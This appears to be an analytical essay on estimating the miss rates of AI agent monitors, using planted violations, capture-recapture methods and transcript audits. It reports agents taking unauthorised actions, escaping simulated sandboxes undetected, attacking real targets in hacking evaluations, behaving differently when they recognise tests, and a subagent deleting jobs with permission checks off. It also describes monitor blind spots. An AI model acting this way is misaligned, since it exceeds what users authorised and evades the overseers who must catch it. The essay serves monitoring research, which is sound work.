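"Silent" also covers cases with no monitor at all. In one court case, a lawyer filed citations that ChatGPT had invented, and no automatic check was in place to review them before they reached the court. The UK Post Office inquiry examined accounting software, in use from 1999, whose errors led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people. Both were serious failures of oversight, but they show very little about how well monitors for AI agents work.

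The way the incidents were chosen distorts the silent share in both directions. Bajaj selected incidents with documented harm. A violation that a monitor catches in time seldom harms anyone or ends up in court, so most successes are missing and the share looks too high. Undiscovered failures are also missing, which makes it look too low. Nobody knows which effect is larger. Even if the 36 incidents were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be between about 37% and 68%.

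The survey suggests that silent failures are common among serious incidents that became public, but the 53% figure is not the miss rate of AI monitors.

The survey also lacks real incidents in its class for monitoring blind spots, missing response plans and failed escalation. All six incidents in that class are synthetic, because Bajaj found no sufficiently documented public incident that belonged only there. Yet failures of this kind let OpenAI's agents continue from May to July. Companies probably have such failures often and seldom publish them.

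### What incident reports leave out

Nearly everything known about what OpenAI's staff saw in May and June comes from OpenAI. METR's investigators spent six days at the company, but OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR's review didn't cover OpenAI's own investigation process or the earlier incidents during training. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise.

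METR also acknowledges that its data lacked a small part of the relevant activity, and that there was so much of the rest that it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents it calls "often-unreliable". It didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and says this influenced some judgement calls in the drafting. Charnock and colleagues add that the investigators could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

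First accounts of incidents can also change. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It later concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased and reckless way, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. It also raised the number of incidents from three to four.

The cluster of disclosures in the summer of 2026 partly reflects which companies searched for incidents. Anthropic's incidents had been in its records for months, and it found three of them within two days of starting to search. From outside, a company that has never searched its old transcripts looks the same as one that searched thoroughly and found nothing, because neither has such incidents to report.

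## How well planted violations predict detection of real ones

Real incidents are too rare to yield a reliable miss rate, so most published miss rates come from planted violations. To learn whether such a rate carries over, someone has to test the same monitor on both planted and real cases. The clearest published comparison is for Claude Code's auto mode. In March 2026, Anthropic reported error rates on three sets of cases:

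| Set of cases | Number | Fast filter alone | Both stages | 95% interval, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by staff (harmless actions blocked) | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% | 0.3 to 0.5% |
| Real overeager actions (missed) | 52 | 6.6% | 17% | 9 to 30% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data (missed) | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% | 4 to 7% |

The intervals are calculated from the size of each set, not taken from Anthropic, assuming that cases are independent. If many of the 1,000 synthetic attempts are variations on a few templates, the interval for that set should be wider.

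An overeager action is one where the agent is trying to help but goes further than the user authorised, for example by using a credential it happened to find. The gate missed these about three times as often as the synthetic leaks, and the intervals don't overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. It is tempting to conclude that synthetic violations are too easy. But the two sets also contain different kinds of violation:

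| | Overeager actions | Data leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 17% missed | no figure |
| Synthetic | no figure | 5.7% missed |

Measuring the effect of realism would require a value for one of the empty cells, such as the miss rate on synthetic overeager actions. HackBench includes natural and planted cases of the same general kind, but its published scores combine the two.

The miss rate on the synthetic cases was a poor estimate of the rate on the real ones, but the effect of a design change was similar on both. Adding the reasoning stage multiplied the miss rate by 2.6 on the real cases and by 3.2 on the synthetic ones. The 2.6 is rough, because the fast filter missed only three or four of the 52 real cases. Planted cases may be more useful for comparing two versions of a monitor than for predicting how many violations either will miss.

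### How Anthropic gathered the 52 real cases

Anthropic took the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later check had flagged it, so the set excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed. Such actions may be common, since testers in Anthropic's later study approved 86% of the planted dangerous commands. Actions that people overlook are probably also harder for a classifier to catch, which would make 17% an underestimate.

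During development, Anthropic also used its real cases to tune the fast filter and to compare different inputs for the classifier. This is another reason to suspect that the miss rate on new cases would be higher.

### Danger recognised, consent misread

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion or a force-push (which overwrites a code repository's history), but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. A user might have asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) without mentioning a force-push, or have approved one similar action earlier. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the prompt, but found no revision whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

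This suggests a more specific explanation for the gap than realism. Sending a company's credentials to an unknown server is wrong in almost any session, so the classifier can usually judge it from the command. Whether deleting a branch is wrong depends on what the user asked for. If auto mode is weak at judging consent, its miss rate on any set of cases will depend heavily on how many of them require that judgment.

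### Why a stress test found an 81% miss rate

In every case in Ji and colleagues' test, the correct decision depends on whether the action was authorised. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the unauthorised actions (95% interval 74 to 87%) and blocked 19.8% of the authorised ones, about fifty times Anthropic's false-positive rate.

The test placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side. In one case, the user asks the agent to "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812". The agent may cancel job-dev-4812-a but not job-dev-4812-s. The classifier never receives the list of who owns each job, because that list is a tool result.

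These look-alike targets seem to have mattered more than vague wording. Ji and colleagues phrased the requests at four levels, from an explicit command that names the target to a remark that something "could use attention". The miss rate was 80.8% for the most explicit requests and 87.8% for the vaguest, and one of the two middle levels had the lowest rate, 72.7%. The experiment was too small to settle the question, and Ji and colleagues draw no conclusion from these differences. But if unclear wording were the main problem, the explicit requests should have had a much lower miss rate.

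The classifier also responded to how risky an action looked, whether or not the user had authorised it. It caught 12% of unauthorised actions in low-impact settings and 25% in high-impact ones, such as production systems, but its false-positive rate also rose from 9% to 35%.

The choice of actions to count matters as well. Ji and colleagues left out read-only actions and counted each change separately, so a session with ten unauthorised changes counts ten times. When the agent retried a blocked command, that counted again, which inflated the false positives. One of the four task types, deleting old stored files, supplied 84 of the 142 unauthorised actions. The miss rate falls as the count narrows:

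| Unauthorised actions counted | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 115 of 142 | 81.0% |
| Those that reached the classifier | 64 of 91 | 70.3% |
| Those that reached it, excluding the stored-files task | 35 of 56 | 62.5% |

The first step removes the in-project file edits, which skip the classifier. It also removes 42 authorised edits, which raises the false-positive rate from 19.8% to 31.9%. The figure in the last row is still far above 17%, and the look-alike targets are the most likely reason for most of the remaining difference.

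Labeling errors can't explain the gate's high miss rate. A person checked 50 of the labels and disagreed with the judge model on 6. If the same share of all 253 labels were wrong, and every error had added a miss, removing those roughly 30 misses would still leave a miss rate of 76%.

The two results are compatible because they describe different kinds of work. Anthropic's figures are more relevant to a developer whose agent mostly edits and tests code. For agents that clean up jobs and files on shared servers, the stress test is a closer match, though it covers only four synthetic tasks.

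### The argument that planted cases are a fair proxy

Using a miss rate on planted cases to predict the miss rate on real ones relies on three premises:

1. The planted cases cover the kinds of violation that occur, in roughly the right proportions.
2. Within each kind, planted violations are about as hard to spot as real ones.
3. The agent and the monitor treat a planted case as they would treat a real one.

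Mutation testing depends on a similar argument about code, and the evidence that mutants resemble real faults is mixed.

A little algebra separates the first premise from the other two. For each kind of violation *k*, let *w* be its share of real violations and *p* its share of planted ones, and let *m* and *q* be the monitor's miss rates on the real and planted violations of that kind. Then

$$M_{\text{real}} - M_{\text{planted}} = \sum_k (w_k - p_k)\,q_k \;+\; \sum_k w_k\,(m_k - q_k)$$

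The first sum is the error from planting the wrong mix of cases, and the second is the error from planting cases that are easier or harder to detect than real ones. Nobody can calculate either sum for auto mode, because there is no published *q* for overeager actions and no published *m* for data leaks.

#### Kinds of violation

The estimated miss rate can be far off if the planted set has the wrong mix of violation types, even when every planted case is realistic. Suppose a monitor misses 17% of overeager actions and 6% of data leaks, whether real or planted. If real violations are 90% overeager actions and 10% leaks, but the planted set has the opposite proportions, the estimated miss rate is 7.1% and the true rate is 15.9%.

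Even if a team knows the proportions and corrects them, its planted violations will leave out any kind it never thought of. Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous: overeagerness, honest mistakes, hostile instructions in something it reads, and goals of its own. Anthropic tuned the classifier to the first two because it had examples of them. The Claude models that attacked real organisations during hacking exercises don't fit neatly into any of the four categories, since they were doing the task they had been given.

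How a violation is carried out matters as well as its motive. Someone planting violations for Ji and colleagues' test would probably have planted the usual commands, not the direct file edits that the agents often made. The premise that planted violations are carried out the same way as real ones is the most likely to fail, because people plant the violations they already have in mind and have usually built the monitor around the same ones.

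#### How hard the cases are to spot

Planted violations can be harder to detect than real ones, as well as easier. Many of Anthropic's synthetic leaks disguise what the command does, but an agent that sincerely wants to help has no reason to disguise its commands. The disguise might hide the leak from the classifier, or it might be the feature that the classifier detects.

When a violation depends on whether the user authorised an action, the difficulty of detecting it depends on the conversation rather than the command. A force-push after the request "clean up the PR" is hard to detect because the request almost covers it. A planted force-push in a session about something else would be much easier. One way to control for this is to keep the command fixed and change only the authorisation, as *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) does in 50 scenarios with four versions each. A monitor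 that uses only the command will produce the same result for all four versions of a scenario.

How hard real violations are to detect also changes as agents improve. AISI had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out in the weakest sandbox succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused, which were 64% of Mythos 5.2's total. AISI also tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. However, the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

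Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in their technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make agents easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. Violations collected from last year's agents may therefore be too easy a test for a monitor of this year's agents.

#### Cases from the monitor's own model family

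Auto mode's agent and classifier are both Claude models. If a Claude model also writes the planted violations, all three may overlook the same kinds of violation. The classifier would then do well partly because the planted set leaves out cases it would miss. Anthropic doesn't say which model generated its synthetic leaks.

There is little evidence about the size of this effect. GLM-5.2 planted the hacks in HackBench and still scored lowest of the eight monitors, so writing the cases gave it no obvious advantage, though it may have been the weakest model in the group.

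Labels raise the same concern. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) uses 128 hand-written scenarios that Claude labelled twice. The two sets of labels matched on whether an action was authorised in every scenario, but matched on whether it was harmful in only 104. A third Claude pass settled the 24 disagreements. A person who was not an author then checked those 24 cases and 16 others, and confirmed all 40 labels.

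Two passes by one model can easily make the same mistake, and 16 correct labels out of 16 are compatible with an error rate of up to about 17% in the unchecked cases. Each scenario also comes with a list of permitted actions, which real sessions lack, and this explains the perfect agreement on authorisation.

Swapping the classifier's model can show how much the model family matters. *Shall We Approve?* ran auto mode with its normal rules and prompt but used an OpenAI model as the classifier. A team could test the Claude and OpenAI classifiers on one set of cases written by Claude and another written by people. If the Claude classifier does better only on the cases written by Claude, its lead probably comes from the shared model family.

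### Agents and monitors that recognise a test

The third premise fails if a model can tell that a case is planted and acts differently as a result. At least the first of these is now common. In UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

A model can suspect a test and carry on as normal, so the effect on its choices matters more than the suspicion itself. In its audit of the released model, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal state and linked awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36% for three other recent Claude models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave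 better or worse, or by how much.

Experiments elsewhere found effects in both directions:

- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, stating that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%. Fable 5.1's barely moved, from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it tentative.
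- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in safety evaluations and in similar production situations. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling the agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the evaluation's objective did, and a wrong objective moved the results in the opposite direction from the right one.
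- Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied a model that had tried to attack real people during one of AISI's hacking evaluations. In replications, it often argued, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed.

The first two results may conflict less than they seem to. peralice's added line mentions agent behaviour, so it reveals part of the objective as well as the fact that this is a test.

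All these experiments measure how often agents misbehave, not how often a monitor catches them, so they are only indirectly relevant to recall. When a live agent recognises a planted temptation and resists it, the monitor has no violation to catch and the case doesn't count towards recall. The violations that remain may differ from those the same agent would commit in real work.

HackBench edited violations into finished transcripts, so the test did not depend on whether an agent chose to commit them. But transcripts edited this way can still contain remarks about being in a test, which can mislead a monitor that reads them, as happened to Anthropic's reasoning-based monitor in the Mythos 5 case. Deleting such remarks from planted transcripts would hide this weakness in the monitor.

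The monitor is often a language model too, and it could become stricter when it recognises a planted case. None of these experiments measures that. A simple check is to give the monitor the same borderline transcripts with and without a line stating that they come from a test. If the line changes the monitor's verdicts, its recall on planted cases may not predict its recall on real ones.

A gate's decision can also depend on how the tester provokes the violation. *Ajar* (2026), a study of defences for agents, got Claude Code to propose particular calls by putting them in the system prompt, which holds the agent's standing instructions. When the same instructions were in the user's message instead, Claude Code's auto mode allowed every call. Allowing them is reasonable for a gate that treats the user's messages as consent, but anyone who planted violations this way would have measured a 100%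 miss rate. The agent also never issued some of the calls, so auto mode's score covers fewer cases than the other defences' scores.

### Remedies and what they cost

Replaying real violations avoids most of these problems, but there are seldom enough of them. Estimating a miss rate of about 17% to within five percentage points takes roughly 220 cases, more than four times as many as Anthropic had. Each case requires an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to notice. UK AISI uses a monitor to look for cheating in its evaluations, and estimated the monitor's miss rate on examples that people had identified by hand. It treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds, which is sensible because the examples can't include cheating that people overlooked.

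Holding some cases back until the monitor is finished, as Apollo did in its pilot with auto mode, prevents tuning from making the result look better than it should. When there are few real cases, though, the held-out set is small and the estimate is imprecise. If Anthropic had held back half of its 52 cases and the gate had missed four of those 26, the interval for the miss rate would have run from 6% to 34%. Each time the team changes the monitor in response to the result, the held-out set also becomes a little more like tuning data.

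A separate team is less likely to share the developers' assumptions about what violations look like. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test their monitors, which the companies often build from their own models. They write for Apollo, which does this kind of work, so they have a stake in the proposal. The company has to give the evaluators access to confidential systems, and they need time to learn what its agents normally do. Otherwise they may plant violations that no agent there would commit. Much of the benefit is also lost if they use the company's own model to write the test cases.

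A team can check whether planted transcripts are realistic by mixing them with real ones and asking a model to pick out the planted ones. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) similarly analysed whether models could distinguish its simulated scenarios from deployment. If the model succeeds, the team can fix the features it relied on. If it fails, the monitor probably can't distinguish them either, though the planted cases may still be the wrong kinds of violation. The check requires real transcripts, which can contain users' private data.

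Reporting results by type of violation takes no extra analysis, but it requires many more cases. Auto mode has more than twenty default block rules. If 1,000 planted violations were spread evenly over twenty rules, each rule would have 50, and its miss rate would be about as uncertain as the one from the 52 real cases. Even so, readers could weight the types to match their own agents' work. In Ji and colleagues' test, auto mode missed 53% of the unauthorised actions in job cancellation and 93% in the stored-files task, so the 81% would badly mislead a company whose agents only cancel jobs. A type with no planted cases should still get a row, with the miss rate left blank.

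## From results on planted cases to a claim about missed violations

A monitor that catches 100 planted violations out of 100 may still miss some. If the trials are independent, a monitor with a true miss rate of 1% would catch all 100 about 37% of the time. The team can therefore claim only an upper limit on the miss rate.

If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of catching *n* independent violations in a row is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *m* at which that chance falls to 5%:

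$$m_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 100 clean trials the limit is about 3%. As *R-BED* (2026) calculates, it takes 29 clean trials to get the limit below 10%, 299 to get it below 1% and 2,995 to get it below 0.1%. A monitor that misses a few cases can still meet the same limit, but the team needs more trials, and it should fix the number in advance:

| Limit to claim | Trials needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
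|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Under 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Under 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

These limits are one-sided. *Physical AI* (2026) gives a limit of 13.9% after 20 clean trials, but the two-sided convention would give 16.8%, so a team should state which convention it used.

A clean result is also weaker evidence when the rates in question are low. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far a clean result should shift the odds between a high rate of harmful outputs and a rate half as high. The same arithmetic applies to miss rates. After 520 clean trials, the odds shift by a factor of about 14 in favour of a 0.5% miss rate over a 1% rate, but by a factor of only 1.3 in favour of 0.05% over 0.1%. A team can therefore rarely use clean runs to show that its monitor has improved from one very low miss rate to another.

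### 720 attempts or 72 scenarios

The formula applies to independent trials, and repeated runs of one test case are seldom independent. For example, in July 2026 Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, tested Claude Code with prompt injections, running each of 72 scenarios ten times. Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running in auto mode.

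If all 720 count as independent, the upper limit on the attack success rate is 0.4%. If the ten runs of a scenario always come out the same way, there are really only 72 trials and the limit is 4.1%. Statisticians describe the cases in between with a correlation *ρ* among runs of the same scenario. For *n* runs in groups of *k*, the number of independent trials they are worth is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

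| Correlation between runs of a scenario | Independent trials they are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 379 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.1% |

Nobody can estimate the correlation between repeats when no attack succeeds, because every run has the same outcome. The results for another agent might help. In the equivalent mode of OpenAI's Codex, 42 of 720 attacks (5.83%) succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. The repeats were close to copies of one another if those successes came from five scenarios, but nearly independent if they came from 42. Anthropic doesn't give the breakdown, so 4% is the safer figure to quote for new scenarios. Even that may be too low, since the attackers had optimised all 72 scenarios against one older model.

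The repeats are still useful, because ten clean runs limit that scenario's success rate to 26%, whereas the team would learn almost nothing about it from a single clean run. But they don't make the set of scenarios more varied. Similarly, a daily test signal that passes for 300 days is 300 runs of one case, so it doesn't support a claim that the monitor misses under 1% of violations.

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which tests an evaluation method on faults in AI components, handles this well. It reports no false detections in 20 independent components and bases its conclusion on the resulting upper limit of 13.9% for the false-detection rate. Counting the same data in 54 finer units would lower the limit to 5.4%, but the paper treats that count as descriptive only. Developers' own reports are often harder to interpret. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under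 Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results published by AI companies. OpenAI's came from repeated runs of a single task, and Anthropic's counted tasks that a model had up to 30 attempts to solve. A 0% reported without a denominator could also be a rounded figure rather than zero events.

A second problem with using the 720 attempts as evidence about auto mode is that the attacks rarely succeeded even with permission checks switched off. Against Anthropic's latest models, they succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, or less than once in 720 attempts. A gate that blocked nothing would have had roughly an even chance of showing no successful attacks with any one model. The result puts an upper limit on how often attacks succeed against the model and its safeguards together. To measure the gate's own miss rate, Anthropic would have to count only the attempts in which the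 model proposed the action the attacker wanted.

### Error seeding

A miss rate doesn't tell a team how many real violations got past its monitor last month. Harlan Mills proposed a way to estimate that kind of number for software in 1972, according to Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*. An engineer plants errors in a program, and a tester who doesn't know which errors are planted looks for all of them. The share of planted errors that the tester finds then serves as an estimate of the share of real ones found:

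$$\text{real violations} \approx \frac{\text{real violations found} \times \text{violations planted}}{\text{planted violations caught}}$$

Suppose a monitor catches 80 of 100 planted violations and finds 12 real ones over the same period. The estimated total is 12 × 100/80 = 15 real violations, which would mean the monitor missed three.

Now suppose the monitor catches only half of real violations. The 12 it found are then half of 24, so it missed 12. The team would still have the same data, 80 of 100 planted violations caught and 12 real ones found, and would still report three missed violations. Briand and colleagues cite an objection from 1984 that planted software errors are much easier to find than natural ones. For an AI monitor, planted violations could be easier or harder to catch than real ones. If they are easier, the estimate of missed violations will be too low.

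The estimate of three missed violations is also imprecise. Even if the monitor catches exactly 80% of real violations, finding 12 is compatible at the 95% level with a total of up to 19, in which case it would have missed seven.

If the monitor has found no real violations, the formula gives zero whatever the recall, which is not a safe conclusion. An upper limit on the number of violations is more useful. A monitor with 80% recall would miss two independent violations in a row only 4% of the time, so finding none is evidence that there was at most one. With 50% recall, there could have been four. But real violations often come in groups. If an agent repeats one forbidden action 50 times in a form that the monitor can't recognise, the monitor will miss all 50.

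### Two monitors in place of planted violations

A team can also estimate missed violations by running two monitors on the same traffic and comparing what they catch, without planting anything. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by catching, marking and releasing some animals, then counting how many of the next catch have marks. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force, applies the method to two people debugging one program. According to the report, if all errors are equally easy to find, the statistics are the same as for Mills's method, with the first person's finds taking the place of the planted errors.

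Suppose monitor A flags 30 real violations, monitor B flags 24, and 18 of these are the same. A caught 18 of B's 24, or 75%. If A also caught 75% of all violations, the total is 30/0.75 = 40. The two monitors together found 36, so both missed four:

| | B flagged | B missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flagged | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| A missed | 6 | 4 (estimated) | 10 |
| Total | 24 | 16 | 40 |

In general, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate of the total is A's count times B's count, divided by the number they share. For small counts, statisticians prefer Chapman's version, which adds one to each of the three numbers and subtracts one from the result. It gives 39.8 here, and it still works when the monitors have no finds in common.

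A small change in the overlap can change the estimate a lot. In the Air Force report's example, one person finds 20 errors and the other finds 25. If they share six, the estimated total is 83, but if they share four, it is 125. People also have to confirm each flag before it goes into the calculation, because false alarms that only one monitor raises increase the counts without increasing the overlap, which makes the estimate too high.

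#### When the monitors share a blind spot

The estimate depends on the monitors' misses being independent. If the example also included 20 violations in an encoding that neither monitor can read, the counts would still be 30, 24 and 18 and the estimate would still be 40, but the true total would be 60.

A partial blind spot can also cause this. Suppose there are 100 violations, half easy and half hard, and two monitors that each catch 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. On average, each monitor flags 50 and they share 41, so the estimated total is 50 × 50/41 = 61. Together they flag 59, so the team would conclude that the monitors missed two violations instead of the actual 41.

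Anthropic's study of permission prompts can be used to check the method on real data because the total is known. Testers blocked 143 dangerous commands and auto mode blocked 937, including 137 that the testers also blocked. The formula estimates a total of 978, which implies that both missed 35. There were actually 1,053 dangerous commands, and both missed 110. The usual 95% interval, 947 to 1,008, excludes the true total. The testers and the classifier have very little in common, yet the estimate accounted for less than a third of the commands that both missed. It would probably be less accurate for two monitors built on the same model.

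Monitors that look for different things cause the opposite error. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and one that watches data transfers may rarely catch the same violation, which makes the estimate too high. Overestimating is less dangerous, but a team usually can't tell which error it is making.

### What software inspection studies found

In software engineering, Briand and colleagues tested several of these estimators on requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects each, which NASA professionals had inspected in 1994 and 1995. For every possible team of two to six inspectors, they compared the estimates with the true number of defects. The estimates were mostly too low, and no estimator was satisfactory with fewer than four inspectors. With three, the best estimator was typically 27% too low, and some of the others occasionally produced extreme overestimates.

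Other studies broadly agree. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, by Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, also found that the estimates were too low, and reduced the error with a correction based on experience. *Evaluation of capture recapture models* used defects that had arisen naturally in student projects, and found that the estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after a second. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, a review by Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, found that most evaluations recommended the jackknife, an estimator that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. The review also noted a lack of experience using the estimates in practice.

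A biased estimate can still lead to the right decision. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, describe a document with 30 defects, of which inspectors find 20. The organisation wants to repeat any inspection that finds less than 57% of the defects. If the estimated total is 20% too low, at 24, the inspectors appear to have found 83% of the defects rather than 67%. Both are above 57%, so the inspection is not repeated. In simulations with 30 defects, Chapman's estimator gave better decisions than never repeating an inspection.

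An underestimate is less reassuring for a safety team because it makes the search look more complete than it was, so the team's wrong decisions will mostly be to stop looking. The result is only a rough minimum. If two monitors have found 36 violations and the formula estimates a total of 60, the team has good reason to keep searching, but if it estimates 37, the team has learned very little.

### Recent uses on AI systems

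No capture-recapture estimate for an AI safety monitor seems to have been published, but researchers have used the method on related problems. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) used a keyword search and a language-based classifier to find one type of market in a sample of 2,000. The search flagged 49 markets and the classifier flagged 56, with 30 in common, which gives an estimated total of 91 (95% interval 78 to 104). The paper treats this estimate as a diagnostic rather than a count, because the two methods probably miss the same markets.

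*An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) estimates the share of users who will run into an undiscovered defect by dividing the number of defects seen exactly once by the number of encounters. By analogy, if a team has confirmed 200 violations and six of them are each the only example of their type, about 3% of future violations should be of types the team hasn't seen. The estimator worked well on simulated data, but on a monitor's output it would cover only the types that the monitor can flag.

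*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) suggests that the second searcher should be a person. The study compared nine sets of literature search results, produced by people and language models, on 316 relevant papers. Seven papers appeared in only one set, and in every case people had produced that set. The study can't measure how many papers everyone missed, because the list of 316 includes only papers that at least one search found.

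### Reading a random sample of unflagged traffic

The direct way to find out what a monitor misses is to have people read a random sample of the transcripts it didn't flag. Random selection keeps the monitor's blind spots from affecting which ones they read. Reading this sample addresses what *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025) calls the critical problem in capture-recapture, estimating how many cases no source has caught.

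The difficulty is cost. Suppose a company's agents produce a million transcripts a month, of which 100 contain a violation, and the monitor flags 80 of those. The other 20 are somewhere among nearly a million unflagged transcripts. If people read 1,000 of these at ten minutes each, they have a 98% chance of finding none of the 20. This is what the company could claim after an audit that found nothing:

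| Unflagged transcripts read | Hours of reading | Upper limit on missed violations | Lowest recall consistent with the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 170 | 3,000 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 1,700 | 300 | 21% |
| 30,000 | 5,000 | 100 | 44% |

So 5,000 hours of reading would show only that the monitor catches at least 44% of violations, when it actually catches 80%. An audit of that size also has a 46% chance of finding at least one of the 20 missed violations, which would raise the upper limit on the number missed.

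Measuring recall takes even more reading than setting a lower bound on it. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, checked AI scanners that look for problems such as leaked answers in agent transcripts. They calculated that a usable estimate of a scanner's recall needs about 100 confirmed positives. To find that many, people have to read about 1,000 transcripts if 10% have the problem, and about a million if one in 10,000 does.

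#### Sampling some transcripts more heavily

Mohl and colleagues saved some of this work by sampling flagged and unflagged transcripts separately, aiming for 25 of each per benchmark, and weighting each sampled transcript by the number of transcripts it represented. A team could also read more of the transcripts that scored just below the monitor's threshold, where misses are likely to be more common.

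The weights can make the result unstable. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) checked a model that searches police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy. People read 25 of the 1,467 low-scoring reports, so each stood for about 59. The only miss they found was in a more heavily sampled group and counted as about five misses. If it had been among the 25, the estimated number of misses would have been roughly twelve times as high. Mohl and colleagues had the same problem, and their interval for one scanner's recall ran from 42% to 100%.

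Heavier sampling near the threshold also helps only if the missed violations score near it. The monitor scores violations in its blind spots as clearly harmless, so they fall into the group that people read least.

#### Readers miss things too

All these figures assume that readers recognise every violation they see. Mohl and colleagues allow for errors when they calculate how many clean transcripts it takes to show that a problem affects fewer than 5% of transcripts. Perfect readers would need 59. Readers who catch 80% of cases need about 75, and a scanner that catches half needs about 120. If readers caught only 13.6%, as the testers did with dangerous commands, they would need about 440. A team can measure its readers' recall by mixing planted violations into the audit sample, although planted cases may not be as hard to spot as real ones.

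Auditing only the sessions where a violation would do the most damage would take less time. If 20,000 of the million sessions had write access to production systems, reading 3,000 unflagged ones at random would take 500 hours. If none contained a violation, the upper limit on missed violations in that group would be 18. The company could make no claim about the other 980,000 sessions, but the limit would be low enough to be useful for the ones it worries about most.

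## Coverage figures and what they leave out

Few teams have thousands of hours to read transcripts, so they tend to quote figures that are quicker to collect: the share of traffic they monitor, the share of rules with a test, the share of rules that a test has exercised, or recall on a benchmark. Any of these can be close to 100% for a monitor that stops very little, usually because the denominator omits the cases where the monitor fails.

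### Share of traffic monitored

Traffic coverage measures capture and routing, the first two stages of the monitoring pipeline. It doesn't measure whether the monitor recognises the violations it receives.

The most detailed published figures are Anthropic's. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the company's 186-page document, reproduces the sampling rates of two monitors that read internal traffic after the fact:

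| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Sampling rate |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from common agent programs | Output only | 100% |
| Output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Impactful tool calls from common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

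Anthropic could truthfully report its coverage as either 100%, from the first row, or "about half", the share of tokens from agent programs that reach the second monitor at some point. The 100% figure is for a monitor that doesn't receive the prompt, so it would often have difficulty judging whether the user had authorised an action. A later stage filters out false alarms and leaves about 50 transcripts a week for researchers to read.

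According to rud.is, the hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. If each output is sampled independently, an agent would have to take about 350 forbidden steps in that traffic before the monitor had an even chance of reading at least one. At a 25% sampling rate, three steps would be enough.

The share of tokens monitored can also differ greatly from the share of sessions monitored. If a team monitors ten sessions of 90,000 tokens each but not 100 sessions of 1,000 tokens each, it covers 90% of tokens but only about 9% of sessions. An agent could still delete a database in one of the short, unmonitored sessions.

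These percentages cannot include unlogged activity. rud.is describes a case in which an Anthropic employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions caused the agent to start subagents with permission checks switched off, and one subagent deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned of this from the deletion, not from a monitor. It believes the subagent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

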